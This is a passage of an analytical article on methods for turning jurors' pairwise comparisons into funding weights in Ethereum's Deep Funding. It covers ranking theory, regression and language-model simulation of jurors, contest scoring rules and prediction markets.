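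No formula entirely avoids having to choose a loss. Organisers could at least set the loss and its threshold before they see any answers, and publish the weights that two or three other losses would have produced. If a project's share is 10% under one reasonable loss and 25% under another, the jury's answers do not determine what share it deserves.

### How many comparisons are enough

The n log n rule that Gasquez cites comes from *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012), which deals with comparisons that name only a winner. Its algorithm is based on an imaginary walker who moves from item to item, tending to leave an item for the ones that beat it. An item's weight is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. This works because, with perfect data, a walker at i moves to j at a rate proportional to w_j / (w_i + w_j). If the walker's time is split in proportion to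 the true weights, moves from i to j are as frequent as moves from j to i, so the split stays the same.

They prove that if organisers draw pairs at random from n items, a number of comparisons growing slightly faster than n log n is enough to recover the weights to any desired accuracy as n grows. With many fewer random pairs, some item would probably remain unlinked to the rest. For 98 repositories, 200 random pairs would link them all only about 20% of the time, while 450, which is roughly n log n, would do so about 99% of the time. When the pairs are not random, the number of comparisons needed grows with the bottlenecks in the network, such as two large groups joined by only a few comparisons.

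The theorem assumes that one set of true weights underlies all the answers, that the answers are independent, and that the ratio b between the largest and smallest weights is bounded. The number of comparisons it requires grows with b⁵. Among duemelin's top 15 repositories alone, b is about 9.4, so b⁵ is about 75,000. Negahban and colleagues suggest treating b as a constant and setting aside any item that would win almost every time, but a funder can't exclude a repository such as go-ethereum on those grounds.

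The guarantee is empty for a round of 98 repositories. With the theorem's constants, the guaranteed probability of success is above zero only if each repository meets more than 700 different opponents, and here each has only 97. The theorem describes how the requirement grows for large n, and the method does much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In simulations with 400 items, b = 10 and about 60 opponents per item, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood, and that its error halved when the number of answers per pair quadrupled. But those simulations used about 12,000 pairs, while GG24 had 200 comparisons.

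A rougher calculation suits Deep Funding better, because its jurors do give multipliers. It assumes that errors are independent and as large as in duemelin's fit. With 374 comparisons among 45 repositories, each repository appears in about 17, and the estimated ratio between two typical repositories would be off by a factor of about 2. With GG24's 200 comparisons among 98 repositories, each appears in about four, and the typical error would be a factor of more than 4. That is much larger than most differences that a funder would want its payments to reflect, though better-calibrated answers from the new app would reduce it.

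Too little data can also put the wrong item first. When Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season, the plain version of their algorithm put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second. Each had driven in only one race and finished it well.

### How few answers can change the top

First place can remain insecure even with more data. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a Bradley–Terry ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two neighbours in the ranking, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms that any reversal they report is real, but the search can miss a fragile ranking.

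Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two chatbots, both versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, the second-place version had lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. A loss like that affects a Bradley–Terry fit nearly as much as a single vote can, and the top two scores were very close. In a ranking of web-design models, removing 18 of the 10,501 votes changed the leader.

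The most robust ranking tested was MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Replacing people with a language model as judge did not solve the problem. On Chatbot Arena questions judged this way, nine of 49,938 votes were enough to change the leader.

These are worst cases, because somebody would have to remove exactly the right votes. Losing two at random would almost never matter. A swap between items with nearly equal weights also does little harm if money is allocated by weight, because each item receives almost the same amount either way. A swap matters far more when the ranking has a cut-off, as when GG24 admitted a model's top 80 candidates and dropped the 81st.

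For weights, it is better to check how many dollars depend on each answer. In the five-comparison example with the 999, deleting that answer lowers A's weight from 89% to 40% under least squares. Huang and colleagues need an approximation because they work with tens of thousands of votes. With 200 comparisons, an organiser can refit the weights 200 times, leaving out a different answer each time, and ask a juror to confirm any answer that moves a large sum.

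## Predicting the answers nobody gave

A fitted scale predicts the answer for any two items on it, including pairs that no juror compared. The 171 GG24 comparisons that Ash examined cover 59 repositories, which form 1,711 pairs. If the comparisons link all 59, the scale gives about ten predictions for each answer collected.

The other 39 repositories appear in 3,042 of the 4,753 possible pairs (64%), and any weights for them would fit the jury's answers equally well.

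The trial avoided this problem because jurors had compared all 45 repositories. Gasquez estimates in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that a fit using only their answers would have placed in the top three on the leaderboard. But such a fit can't estimate the weight of a repository that jurors have never compared. That requires outside information, such as facts about the repository, a description of it, an earlier estimate of its weight, or whatever a language model has learned about it.

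GG24 scored its entrants by adding up the absolute differences between their weights and the jury's. Half of this total is the share of the money misplaced, so an error of 0.5 means that a prediction puts a quarter of the money in the wrong place. Entrants reported the errors below themselves, after either measuring them on their own computers or copying them from the public leaderboard.

### Regression on facts about each item

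A regression learns from the covered items how weight relates to facts that anyone can look up, and then applies the same relation to the uncovered ones. One such fact is the number of stars, which are bookmarks that users give a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. With stars alone, the model would be

ln w = a + b × ln(stars).

If the covered repositories give b = 0.5, a repository with four times as many stars gets twice the weight.

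PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, gives an item in a dependency graph a high score when many other high-scoring items depend on it. An entrant writing as i-anasop in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* calculated it for the 98 repositories and found a rank correlation of −0.13 with the jury's weights. With so few repositories, a correlation this small could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that PageRank was uninformative than that it measured the opposite of importance. The entrant explains convincingly that jurors gave the most weight to specifications and to programs that run the network, such as go-ethereum, which other software rarely lists as dependencies. They gave only moderate weight to blst, a cryptography library that 26 of the repositories use.

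I-anasop then fitted a ridge regression to stars, forks (copies made by other developers), size, age, role and a few other facts. The entrant tested it with leave-one-out validation, in which the model predicts each repository after training on all the others. The error was 0.477, so nearly a quarter of the money would have gone to the wrong repositories. Ridge still beat gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns. Another entrant, wizofoz09, also got the best results from ridge. Only 50 of the 98 repositories had published jury weights, few enough for a flexible model to overfit.

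Boosting did better in the GG24 contest on dependencies. An entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* had 162 published weights for the dependencies of three repositories and 45 facts about each dependency. The model predicted how far the jury's weight would differ from the one the organisers' AI had suggested. When the entrant trained on two of the repositories and tested on the third, boosting had an average error of 0.0151 per dependency, compared with 0.0234 for ridge. Most of boosting's advantage probably came from one input, the dependency's rank in the AI's list, which accounted for 60% of the model's gain in accuracy. Weights fall steeply after the first few ranks, and decision trees can fit such a curve more easily than a straight line can.

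An error of 0.0151 is still large, because the average weight among these dependencies is only 3/162, or 0.0185. The errors across each repository's dependencies add up to about 0.63, which means almost a third of the money goes to the wrong dependencies.

The same entrant also ran an easier test, holding out random dependencies from all three repositories, and the error fell to 0.0029. This test was easier because the model was trained on the jury's weights for other dependencies of the same repository. The higher error is the relevant one, because the real task was to predict weights for 80 repositories with no published jury weights.

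Some of what jurors care about is hard to find in the usual facts. Ash's model for dependencies gave go-bip39 about 7% of the credit within Prysm, a program that helps run Ethereum, because go-bip39 is a cryptography library with few alternatives. The jury gave it 0.02%. Prysm uses it only once, when an operator sets up keys. Language models underrated chai, a testing library, giving it between 1 and 4 out of 10. The jury gave it 6%, and Ash found 161 files that import it in the code of Hardhat, a tool for developers.

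Some entrants replaced the regression with their own rules. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* multiplied each repository's score by a multiplier for its category, such as 2.5 for programs that execute transactions. The entrant compared the results with the trial jury's weights and then adjusted the multipliers, which raised the correlation from 0.785 to 0.853. Because the entrant used the same weights to make the adjustments, the improvement doesn't show that the rules would work for repositories the jury never judged.

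### Text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A model can learn which directions in this space go with importance by fitting

s_A − s_B = β · (e_A − e_B),

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two descriptions and β has one coefficient for each number in the list. It can then score any item that has a description. In GG24, Gasquez wrote a short text record for each repository, learned from the public comparisons how jurors responded to such records, and used the result to score all 98.

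A typical small embedding has 384 numbers, so the model has 384 coefficients to fit from only 171 comparisons. Infinitely many choices of β can fit the answers perfectly, and they give different predictions for the uncovered repositories. A penalty on large coefficients picks one of these solutions, but it doesn't supply the missing information. In the trial, Gasquez therefore reduced each embedding to a few distances, such as how close a repository's description was to the contest's instructions. He fed these and GitHub data into several kinds of model, and none predicted new comparisons well.

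The entrant who used boosting for dependencies also tried a measure of embedding similarity, but the model barely used it. We can't tell whether Gasquez's GG24 embeddings helped, because he doesn't report a separate error for them, and he blended their predictions with a prior and let an AI agent make final edits.

One reason to expect little from embeddings is that they mostly capture what a text is about. Two programs that do the same job for Ethereum will have similar descriptions even if one has many times more users. Ash concluded from the jurors' comparisons that jurors rewarded a project's actual impact within its category, such as its market share, and gave no credit for the category alone.

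### Shrinkage towards a prior

A prior is an estimate made before looking at the jury's answers, perhaps from market prices or an earlier round. Shrinkage moves each fitted score towards the prior, and moves it furthest where the jury has given the fewest answers:

s = (n × s_jury + k × s_prior) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of comparisons that involve the item, and k is the number of comparisons that the prior is worth. k equals the typical squared error of one comparison divided by the typical squared error of the prior, both measured in logarithms. In duemelin's fit to the trial data, the squared error of one comparison was about 4.2. If the prior is usually off by a factor of 3, its squared error is (ln 3)², or about 1.2, which makes k about 3.5.

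An item with 17 comparisons, roughly the trial's average, would then take 83% of its score from the jury, and an item with four, roughly GG24's average, would take 53%. An item with no comparisons takes its whole score from the prior. The formula treats the scores of an item's opponents as known, so it gives the jury's answers somewhat too much weight.

Farooq's GG24 entry uses a simpler version that mixes the logarithm of a prior weight with a regression's prediction, in the same proportion for every repository. He justifies it with the James–Stein theorem, which states that shrinking estimates of three or more quantities towards a fixed point by a suitable amount lowers their expected total squared error. But the theorem applies only to the total, so a small project that the prior badly underestimates may lose money even though the average error improves.

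Farooq also trained his regression to reproduce the prior, so it contained no new information about jurors. He lists training on real comparisons as a future improvement and claims no leaderboard score. Another entrant, Hafeez Ullah Qureshi, reports an error of 0.0019, but he trained and tested on the same reference weights, so the low error shows only that his model can copy its prior.

The choice of prior greatly affects the error. When Ash anchored his early GG24 weights on the trial jury, their public error was 0.70, partly because many of the new repositories had no useful comparisons in the trial. Copying the market's prices gave 0.39.

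Two entrants disagreed about how far to trust a direct fit to the same new comparisons. The fit gave large weights to Vyper, a programming language, and Viem, a library for connecting to Ethereum. Wizofoz09 found these weights implausible and used the comparisons only to adjust a prior. Ash took the large weights as evidence that his earlier estimates had been too low, and used the fitted weights. Either could be right, because there were so few answers about each repository. More comparisons involving Vyper and Viem would settle the question.

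### A separate model for each juror

The methods so far predict one collective answer, which limits how well they can match individual jurors. The two estimates of how often trial jurors agreed on a winner, 60% and 63%, imply that each juror takes the majority's side about 72% to 76% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's side will match a given juror no more often than that, so it has to learn how the jurors differ to do better.

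*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) built a model of each stakeholder in a food-donation service and let the models vote on where a donation should go. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to datasets labelled by many people, predicting how each labeller would judge a new example. A user allocates jury seats to people with particular characteristics. The system then repeatedly draws labellers to fill the seats, averages each jury's predicted judgements, and reports the median of those averages. The user therefore chooses the jury's composition explicitly, whereas a single model of all the labellers gives the most influence to whoever answered most.

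Deep Funding has too few answers per juror to fit a model of each juror from that juror's answers alone. In the 407 trial comparisons that Gasquez analysed, the median juror made 12, which can link at most 13 of the 45 repositories. A separate scale for that juror would leave out at least 32 repositories. Individual models would therefore have to share most of what they learned, and they would still need facts or text about an item to score it if no juror had compared it.

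A cheaper option is to fit one common scale and give each juror a single extra number, c, for how strongly that person uses multipliers:

ln r = c × (s_A − s_B) + error

A juror with c = 2 gives multipliers that are the square of what the common scale implies, so the fit can discount them. This might help because when Gasquez removed one juror's 17 comparisons from the trial, the repositories' weights changed by 34% on average. Removing any other juror changed them by less than 6%.

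Discarding difficult jurors seems to work less well. The Bhutanese team in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* tried leaving out people who had answered rarely or inconsistently, and their predictions for held-back comparisons got worse. They concluded that losing the data hurt more than removing the noise helped. Another entry treated jurors with widely varying multipliers as inconsistent, but one of the contest's reviewers pointed out that a person may sincerely like A much more than B, and B only slightly more than C. The reviewer said inconsistency would mean giving different answers to the same question.

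### Language models that answer as jurors

A language model can compare repositories that no juror has seen, because they appear in its training data or it can search for them. Its answers provide simulated coverage of every repository the jury did not cover.

Gasquez tried this in the trial with a committee of nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude. He let them search the web and GitHub, asked which of two repositories had contributed more to Ethereum, and collected 612 comparisons. He then fitted weights to their answers the same way as for human answers. These weights held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest, without any training on jurors' answers. He was also the entrant who found that adding the jurors' answers did not improve the results. When the organisers added repositories, he only had to run a few more comparisons.

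This is the best evidence from Deep Funding that language models carry useful information about what its jurors value. But it comes from 45 well-known projects that people have discussed at length online. Gasquez also warns that running hundreds of comparisons through several models is expensive. One way to lower the cost is to train a small model on the language models' answers. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues found that models trained on data from language models could predict people's choices in persuasion games, in which one player uses words to influence another's decision.

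Gasquez's committee gave general opinions, but Niemerg tried to imitate individual jurors. His trial entry created a persona for each one. The reviewers awarded the idea a special $500 prize, although one objected that it avoided the task of modelling the repositories' weights. For GG24, Niemerg simulated the ten most active jurors, and he reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the results were disappointing. The simulated jurors tended to choose option A when the options were in alphabetical order, and to give round multipliers such as 5 regardless of the likely gap between the projects.

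Averaging the model's answers over both orders corrects the first fault, its bias towards whichever item comes first. If the bias adds b to the log-ratio in favour of the first item and the true difference is d, the model gives d + b with A first and d − b with B first, which average to d. The round multipliers are harder to correct. Real jurors' median multiplier was also 5, so the number is realistic, but if the model answers 5 to every question, we learn only which item won.

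To solve this, Niemerg gave the model a suggested comparison in the prompt, calculated from Gasquez's earlier weights, and told it to disagree with the suggestion less than 10% of the time. The multipliers became consistent, and jurors found the explanations helpful. But the model's answers are mostly Gasquez's weights with explanations added, so their agreement with those weights isn't independent evidence for them.

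Research on voters gives a clearer measure of accuracy, though with older models. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates. The researchers described each volunteer to a language model by age, sex, education, location and political views, and trained it on the choices of half the volunteers. They presented each pair in both orders to counter the model's bias towards one place in the order.

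The best model, Llama 2, predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices. GPT-3.5 and two others managed about 70%, while BERT, a much smaller and older model, got 51%, little better than chance. The language models were generally more accurate than the simple rule that every voter prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. Accuracy varied between social groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes the study as a chapter, still with models from 2024 or earlier.

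This test used new people but kept the policies from the training data. The model trained on half of the 8,719 choices, about 4,360, and each of the 67 policies appeared in roughly 130 of them. The study therefore shows that a model can predict unseen jurors' choices on well-covered items, which is almost the reverse of what Deep Funding needs. Its other finding fits a funder's situation better. The researchers estimated the whole group's preferences more accurately when they added a model's predictions to a random sample of volunteers than when they used the sample alone.

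Language models can also be consistent and still wrong about the group. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models acting as mock jurors in criminal cases returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people, even though the models' decisions varied less. A funder who saw only how much the simulated jurors agreed with one another would not have known about this gap.

In grant-making, the human answers are hard to predict. In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj put agreement between peer reviewers at a kappa of about 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Different reviewers would reverse a quarter of funding decisions. The three propose training AI agents on past evaluations, checking them against real decisions, and then using them to try out new funding rules. The 85% accuracy they cite for modelling individual behaviour comes from earlier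 simulations of people, not grant panels. Where reviewers agree so little, no model could reliably predict each decision, so a simulated panel should be expected to reproduce only the spread of decisions.

### Asking a language model for shares

A language model can also rate items one at a time, which takes far fewer requests than comparing pairs. The ratings are hard to convert into shares of the money, though. The usual conversion treats them like fitted scores, but first divides them by a number called the temperature, which controls how unequal the weights are. For three items rated 9, 8 and 6, the first gets 71% of the money at a temperature of 1, but only 48% at a temperature of 3. The ratings provide no basis for choosing a temperature.

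Ash avoided this step by asking for each repository's share of the funding directly. He had begun by adjusting a long series of GG24 models according to their public scores. Regression on GitHub facts, extra weight for certain categories and weights chosen by hand all left the error between about 0.31 and 0.35. He then used a language model with web search to gather the kind of facts that jurors mention, added these as one input among several, and made small changes. By version 169, the public error had fallen from 0.70 to 0.25.

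That figure makes the result look better than it is, because Ash used the public score to decide which changes to keep. The score also seems to have excluded repositories without published jury weights. Wizofoz09 later brought the score almost to zero while still guessing the weights of 48 repositories.

A better test became possible when the organisers published the weights of 50 repositories. Ash's first model for this data used boosting, with language-model ratings out of 100 among its inputs, and had a leave-one-out error of about 0.302. When he asked the language model for a percentage of the funding instead of a rating, the error fell to about 0.240, so the share of funding misallocated fell from 15% to 12%. This gain is worthwhile but uncertain, because the data covers only 50 repositories.

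Ash still did not trust the language model's shares as final weights. He found its reasons often sensible but its numbers wrong, especially for programs that run the network. When he tested Claude on repositories whose weights he already knew, his first prompt produced poor estimates for Solidity and Prysm. A better prompt fixed some errors, but the estimates still did not reflect how highly the jury rated Vyper and Aderyn, a security tool.

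For his preferred entry, he therefore fitted the weights of the 59 covered repositories to the jury's comparisons and set the 39 uncovered ones by hand. After months of modelling, he had found no better method for these than his own judgement. He asked how many developers relied on each project, whether it was mature, and whether a similar covered project could serve as a reference. He gave the 39 repositories 21% of the total weight. Two alternative entries gave them 19% and 24.5%, so if the weights determined the GG24 payments, the group could receive between about $66,000 and $86,000, depending on the entry.

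He reports a much larger improvement in the contest on dependencies, where asking for shares reduced his public error from 0.36 to 0.075. But he wrote those prompts after the organisers had published the correct answers. The prompt for Prysm told the model that three particular dependencies should each get about 20%, the same share the jury had given them. For the 80 repositories without published answers, he generated prompts automatically from the code and gave the results only a quarter of the weight in his predictions. Testing whether those results helped would require the jury's held-out answers.

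### Which method for how much data

These cases suggest a rough guide. Its boundaries depend on how much jurors disagree and how precise the weights need to be.

| Human answers available | Suitable method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| None | Language-model comparisons in both orders, or market prices | Nobody can tell how well the weights match the jury |
| A few comparisons per item, with some items uncovered | A robust fit, shrunk towards a prior | The prior alone decides what uncovered items receive |
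| About 15 or more comparisons per item, all linked | A robust fit to the answers alone | The fit can't score new items |
| Jury weights for about 50 items, with many others uncovered | Ridge regression on a few facts, including a language model's estimate of each share | Tests must hold out the same kind of item that the model will face |
| Thousands of answers across many items | Boosting, embeddings or further training of a language model | Good results on new people don't guarantee good results on new items |
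| Thousands of answers, with 30 or more from each juror | Separate but connected models of the jurors | Somebody has to decide who sits on the simulated jury |

When the uncovered group is small, asking the jury may take less work than improving the model. Comparing each of the 39 uncovered repositories with four covered ones would take 156 answers, or about 16 jurors answering ten questions each. On the earlier assumptions, the jury would then determine about half of each repository's score. The same coverage for GG24's 3,677 dependency weights would take more than 7,000 comparisons, even if every comparison paired two dependencies that both still needed comparisons.

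## Choosing a model by open contest or market

The methods above can give the same repository very different weights, and most entrants measured their own accuracy. Anyone paying out $350,000 needs a more reliable way to choose a method, and Deep Funding has tried two. In a contest, the organisers score every entry against jurors' answers that the entrants haven't seen, and use the best entry. In a market, traders bet on what the jury will say, and the organisers use the prices.

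### Running a contest

The organisers first publish the items and some of the jury's comparisons. In the 2025 trial, they used 407 comparisons for training and for the public leaderboard. They later published 628 in total, and their reply to a reader in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* implies that the other 221 decided the final ranking. The rules called for each juror's answers to be split equally among training, the public leaderboard and the final score, so that all three would reflect the same people.

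Entrants then upload a file of weights to Pond, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The trial's file had 45 lines, and GG24's file for dependencies had 3,677. Entrants don't have to submit the model that produced the weights, so they can use any method, including typing in numbers by hand. However, the organisers can't run the winning model on new repositories unless its author shares the code. The operators would like future entrants to submit bots, programs that can produce weights for any round. They say GG24 could have reused bots from an earlier contest if entrants had submitted them.

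In GG24, new jury answers kept arriving while the contest was open. One entrant, i-anasop, explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that some of these updated the public leaderboard and the organisers kept the rest for the final score. An entry's score could therefore change even if the entry did not. Duemelin predicted the errors of three entries on originality. One prediction was exact, but the two entries that relied on earlier leaderboard scores did about 0.01 worse than predicted. Duemelin attributed this to the jury having grown between May and June.

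After the deadline, the organisers score every file on the held-out comparisons, pay the prizes and use the weights. In the trial, they divided the money according to the winner's weights alone. They could instead have averaged several entries. Suppose the jury gives two repositories 60% and 40%, one entrant predicts 70% and 30%, and another predicts 50% and 50%. Each entrant puts 10% of the money in the wrong place, but the average of their predictions matches the jury's split. Averaging doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, and it gives extra influence to anyone who submits several similar files.

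The organisers must keep secret which answers they will check. If every pair has the same chance of being in the held-out set, an entry's expected score is its average error over all the pairs, so the best strategy is to predict every pair as well as possible. If an entrant predicts 90% of the pairs perfectly and ignores the rest, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten held-out answers include none of the ignored pairs. With 221 held-out answers, that chance is practically zero.

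In GG24, some pairs were more likely to be compared than others, because jurors partly chose what to compare and the app steered them towards the top repositories. An entrant with limited time could reasonably guess that jurors would rarely check small repositories.

### How the scoring rule affects the winner

The trial scored entries by their squared error in log-ratios. For each held-out comparison, the organisers took the log-ratio that the entrant's weights implied, subtracted the log of the juror's multiplier and squared the result. They then averaged these squares. GG24 instead uses the sum of absolute errors in the weights:

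score = |w_1 − w*_1| + |w_2 − w*_2| + … + |w_n − w*_n|

Here w is the entrant's weight for a repository and w* is the jury's weight, which comes from a Huber fit to the jurors' comparisons. Zero is a perfect score.

Suppose the jury gives A, B and C weights of 60%, 39% and 1%. One entrant predicts 60%, 38% and 2%. The absolute errors are 0, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to a score of 0.02. A second entrant predicts 50%, 49% and 1%, for a score of 0.20. The table also gives each entrant's error under a simplified version of the trial's rule, which uses one comparison per pair and takes the jury's own weight ratios as the correct answers.

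| | Weights of A, B, C | Sum of absolute errors | Part of $350,000 misplaced | Mean squared error in log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 60%, 39%, 1% | | | |
| First entrant | 60%, 38%, 2% | 0.02 | $3,500 | 0.33 |
| Second entrant | 50%, 49%, 1% | 0.20 | $35,000 | 0.08 |

The first entrant wins easily under GG24's rule, and the second wins easily under the trial's. The trial's rule heavily penalises the first entrant for doubling C's weight, although this moves only 1% of the money. GG24's rule suits a funder better because it measures misplaced money directly, but it gives entrants little reason to get small weights right. Predicting 0.2% for a repository that deserves 0.1% doubles the repository's payment but adds only 0.001 to the score.

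The trial's rule also compared entries with jurors' individual answers, which varied so much that even a perfect set of weights would have scored badly. Duemelin's weights had a mean squared error of 4.2 even on the answers they were fitted to. If jurors' errors are independent and of that size, and 221 held-out answers decide the ranking, a model whose ratios are typically off by a factor of 1.5 would lose to a perfect model about 93% of the time. A model typically off by a factor of 1.2 would lose only about 75% of the time. The held-out answers were therefore enough to rule out poor entries, but not to rank the best few of 30 reliably.

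GG24 compares entries with the jury's fitted weights, so this scatter no longer shows up directly in the score. It still affects the result, because one odd answer that shifts those weights also shifts every entry's score.

GG24's other two contests also use absolute errors. Entrants in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* worked out that the originality contest averages the errors over repositories. In the dependency contest, the public score was the sum of all errors in three repositories, divided by three.

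In the main contest, the organisers use Huber loss only to fit the jury's weights, but several early entrants in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* thought their entries would be scored by Huber loss on log-ratios. Mmezirim flattened the weights to avoid penalties for extreme predictions, while collinsaondongu argued that flat weights would score terribly and made them steeper until Solidity had about 37% of the total. Organisers could prevent such confusion by publishing a worked example and the scoring code before the contest opens.

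### Prizes for explanations

Deep Funding also pays for write-ups, because a score doesn't show why a model works. The first contest required one for a share of its $30,000 prize pool, and *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* offered another $20,000 to people who improved the contest's design. In GG24, entrants must explain their method to win any prize, and those with the best explanations share $10,000. Entrants can post their explanations after the contest closes, so they don't have to reveal a method while rivals can still copy it.

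In the trial, five reviewers read the write-ups and awarded $2,000 each to Zoul, Gasquez, Ash, Omniacs and Stuffer. According to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the reviewers mainly judged how insightful each write-up was, and separate prizes rewarded leaderboard results. Omniacs won a prize even though the team admitted to overfitting the leaderboard. One reviewer hesitated because of this, but thought the team's account could help the community run better contests. The reviewers also praised Gasquez's finding, which a leaderboard would not have revealed, that a single juror had a disproportionate effect on the weights.

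A write-up can also look better than the predictions behind it. In GG24, ron12-max submitted a long account of a "production-grade" pipeline, with a correct description of the Huber fit and checks that the weights summed to 1. But the importance ratios used in the fit came from a hash function that turned each pair of repository names into an arbitrary number. ron12-max disclosed that this was a placeholder for a real model. The file was valid, but its weights contained no information about the repositories. Organisers should therefore choose weights by their held-out score and use write-ups to learn from the methods.

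### GG23: predicting a funding round

Gitcoin's 23rd grants round, GG23, had a contest that needed no held-out answers, because the results didn't exist yet. Entrants predicted how $1.5 million would be divided among the projects in the round. Applications closed just before midnight on 31 March 2025 and donations opened at noon on 2 April, which gave entrants 36 hours to study the final list of projects and submit predictions. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid entries. The rules in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge* awarded $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 strictly by leaderboard position, and an entrant's write-up determined only whether they could receive a prize.

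The organisers scored entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between each project's predicted and actual funding. Gasquez won with an error of 0.016. Omniacs DAO followed with 0.0173 and Limonada with 0.018, while the worst entry scored 0.034. Pond's chief technology officer at the time said random guessing usually gives an error of about 0.04.

The best model cut the error of a random guess by about 60%, but random guessing is an easy standard to beat. Giving every returning project the same share as in the previous round would have been a harder one. If the errors are shares of the whole $1.5 million, 0.016 means a typical error of $24,000 per project. That may be acceptable for the largest projects, but it would be much larger than a small grant.

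GG23 also tested a different skill from the one Deep Funding needs. Entrants predicted how much money each project would receive after the public had donated. Useful inputs included the number of contributors, the average contribution in past rounds, and how much favourable attention a project was getting. A model can predict popularity well from such data without being able to predict which software an expert would call important.

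The retrospective suggests using such predictions to estimate funding for projects that didn't take part, flag suspicious results, and provide a backup if fake donors distort a round. An unexpected result doesn't prove manipulation, though, because a project may have released something impressive since the previous round. A backup list lets operators choose the result that favours their friends, and the rules for choosing between lists are unfinished, according to the retrospective. One commenter said he had seen no demand for simulated rounds and asked whether anyone would pay for them.

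### How the market works

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe the market in *Deep Funding*, which has one token for each repository. When the market settles, each token pays its repository's jury weight in dollars, so a token pays 10 cents if the jury gives its repository 10%. Anyone can buy a complete set of tokens for $1, and the set always pays out $1 because the jury's weights sum to 1. This keeps the sum of the prices close to $1.

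At the time of the operators' update, go-ethereum's price was about 3.1 cents. Suppose a trader who thinks the jury will give it 10% buys 1,000 tokens for $31, ignoring the purchase's effect on the price. If the trader is right, the tokens pay $100, a $69 profit. If the jury gives go-ethereum only 2%, the tokens pay $20 and the trader loses $11. A trader who thinks the price is too high can buy complete sets, sell the go-ethereum tokens and keep the rest.

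All the tokens in this market pay out, so the operators need a jury weight for every repository. The originality and dependency markets work differently, because the jury judges only some of their items.

In the originality market, $1 buys a set of claims, one for each repository. If the jury judges ten repositories, the claims for those ten pay 10 cents each and the others pay nothing. A trader can split a claim into an UP token and a DOWN token. If the jury rates a repository's originality at 80%, its UP token pays 8 cents and its DOWN token pays 2. If the jury never judges the repository, the claim and both tokens are worthless, which in effect cancels the bet.

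Traders have to price every repository without knowing which ones the jury will judge. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta compare them to students who study the whole course because any topic could be on the exam. The market for dependencies works the same way. If the jury judges go-ethereum's dependencies, the tokens for those dependencies pay out in proportion to the jury's weights. If it doesn't, those bets are cancelled, but the operators still use the prices to divide the money.

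The operators multiply the three prices together to get each payment. In their go-ethereum example, where the dependencies share $7,000, a dependency priced at 20 cents in the third market would get $1,400. Errors in originality affect the dependencies most. If the market priced originality at 70% instead of the example's 80%, go-ethereum would lose 12.5% of its money, while its dependencies would gain 50%. The example also assumes a weight of 0.1 for go-ethereum, which is higher than its actual price of 3.1 cents. At that price, go-ethereum and its dependencies would share about $10,850.

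### Whether prices filter out the jury's noise

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta argue that market prices can be more accurate than the jury whose answers settle the market. They call the market a "denoisifier". The argument treats the jury's weight for a repository as the sum of three parts:

jury's weight = true weight + bias + noise

Bias is the error that a particular jury would make on average, and noise is the random part of its error. Suppose a repository's true weight is 10%, and the jury is equally likely to give it 6%, 10% or 14%. No trader can know which it will be, so the token is worth its average payout of 10 cents. That price matches the true weight even if the jury later gives 14%.

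Bias is harder to remove because traders can profit from predicting it. If they know the jurors are fans of programming languages, they will pay more for Solidity. The proposed solution is to choose the jurors late or hide their identities until trading ends, so that traders don't know which way the jury leans and can only bet on the true weight.

Hiding the jurors' names removes a bias only if traders can't predict it. The names being hidden conceals individual jurors' quirks, but most Ethereum experts may share some biases, such as favouring projects they have heard of. Traders can learn about these shared biases from the hundreds of comparisons that Deep Funding publishes to train models. A trader who ignored this evidence and bet on a repository's true importance would lose money to one who used it.

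The argument also requires well-informed traders. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta concede that real traders, whom they expect to be mostly AI systems, could only estimate the true weights. If the traders all rely on the same GitHub statistics or the same language model, the price will contain their shared error.

The way the jury's weights are calculated can also make market prices too high. The fit produces scores and takes their exponentials to get weights, so score errors of equal size in opposite directions multiply or divide a weight by the same factor. If a repository's true weight is 1% and the jury is equally likely to double or halve it, the average result is 1.25%. A price that correctly predicts this average would be a quarter above the true weight, even though the jurors are not biased. This affects small repositories with few comparisons most, since their scores are the noisiest.

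For originality and dependencies, the argument also depends on the jury judging a random selection of items. But under the same proposal, the jury would investigate prices that swing widely or that somebody has paid to challenge. Suppose a repository's originality is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, and a challenger who knows the answer pays for a judgement only when it is 50%. UP tokens then pay out only when originality is 50%, so traders should price them at 50%, even though the fair estimate is 70%.

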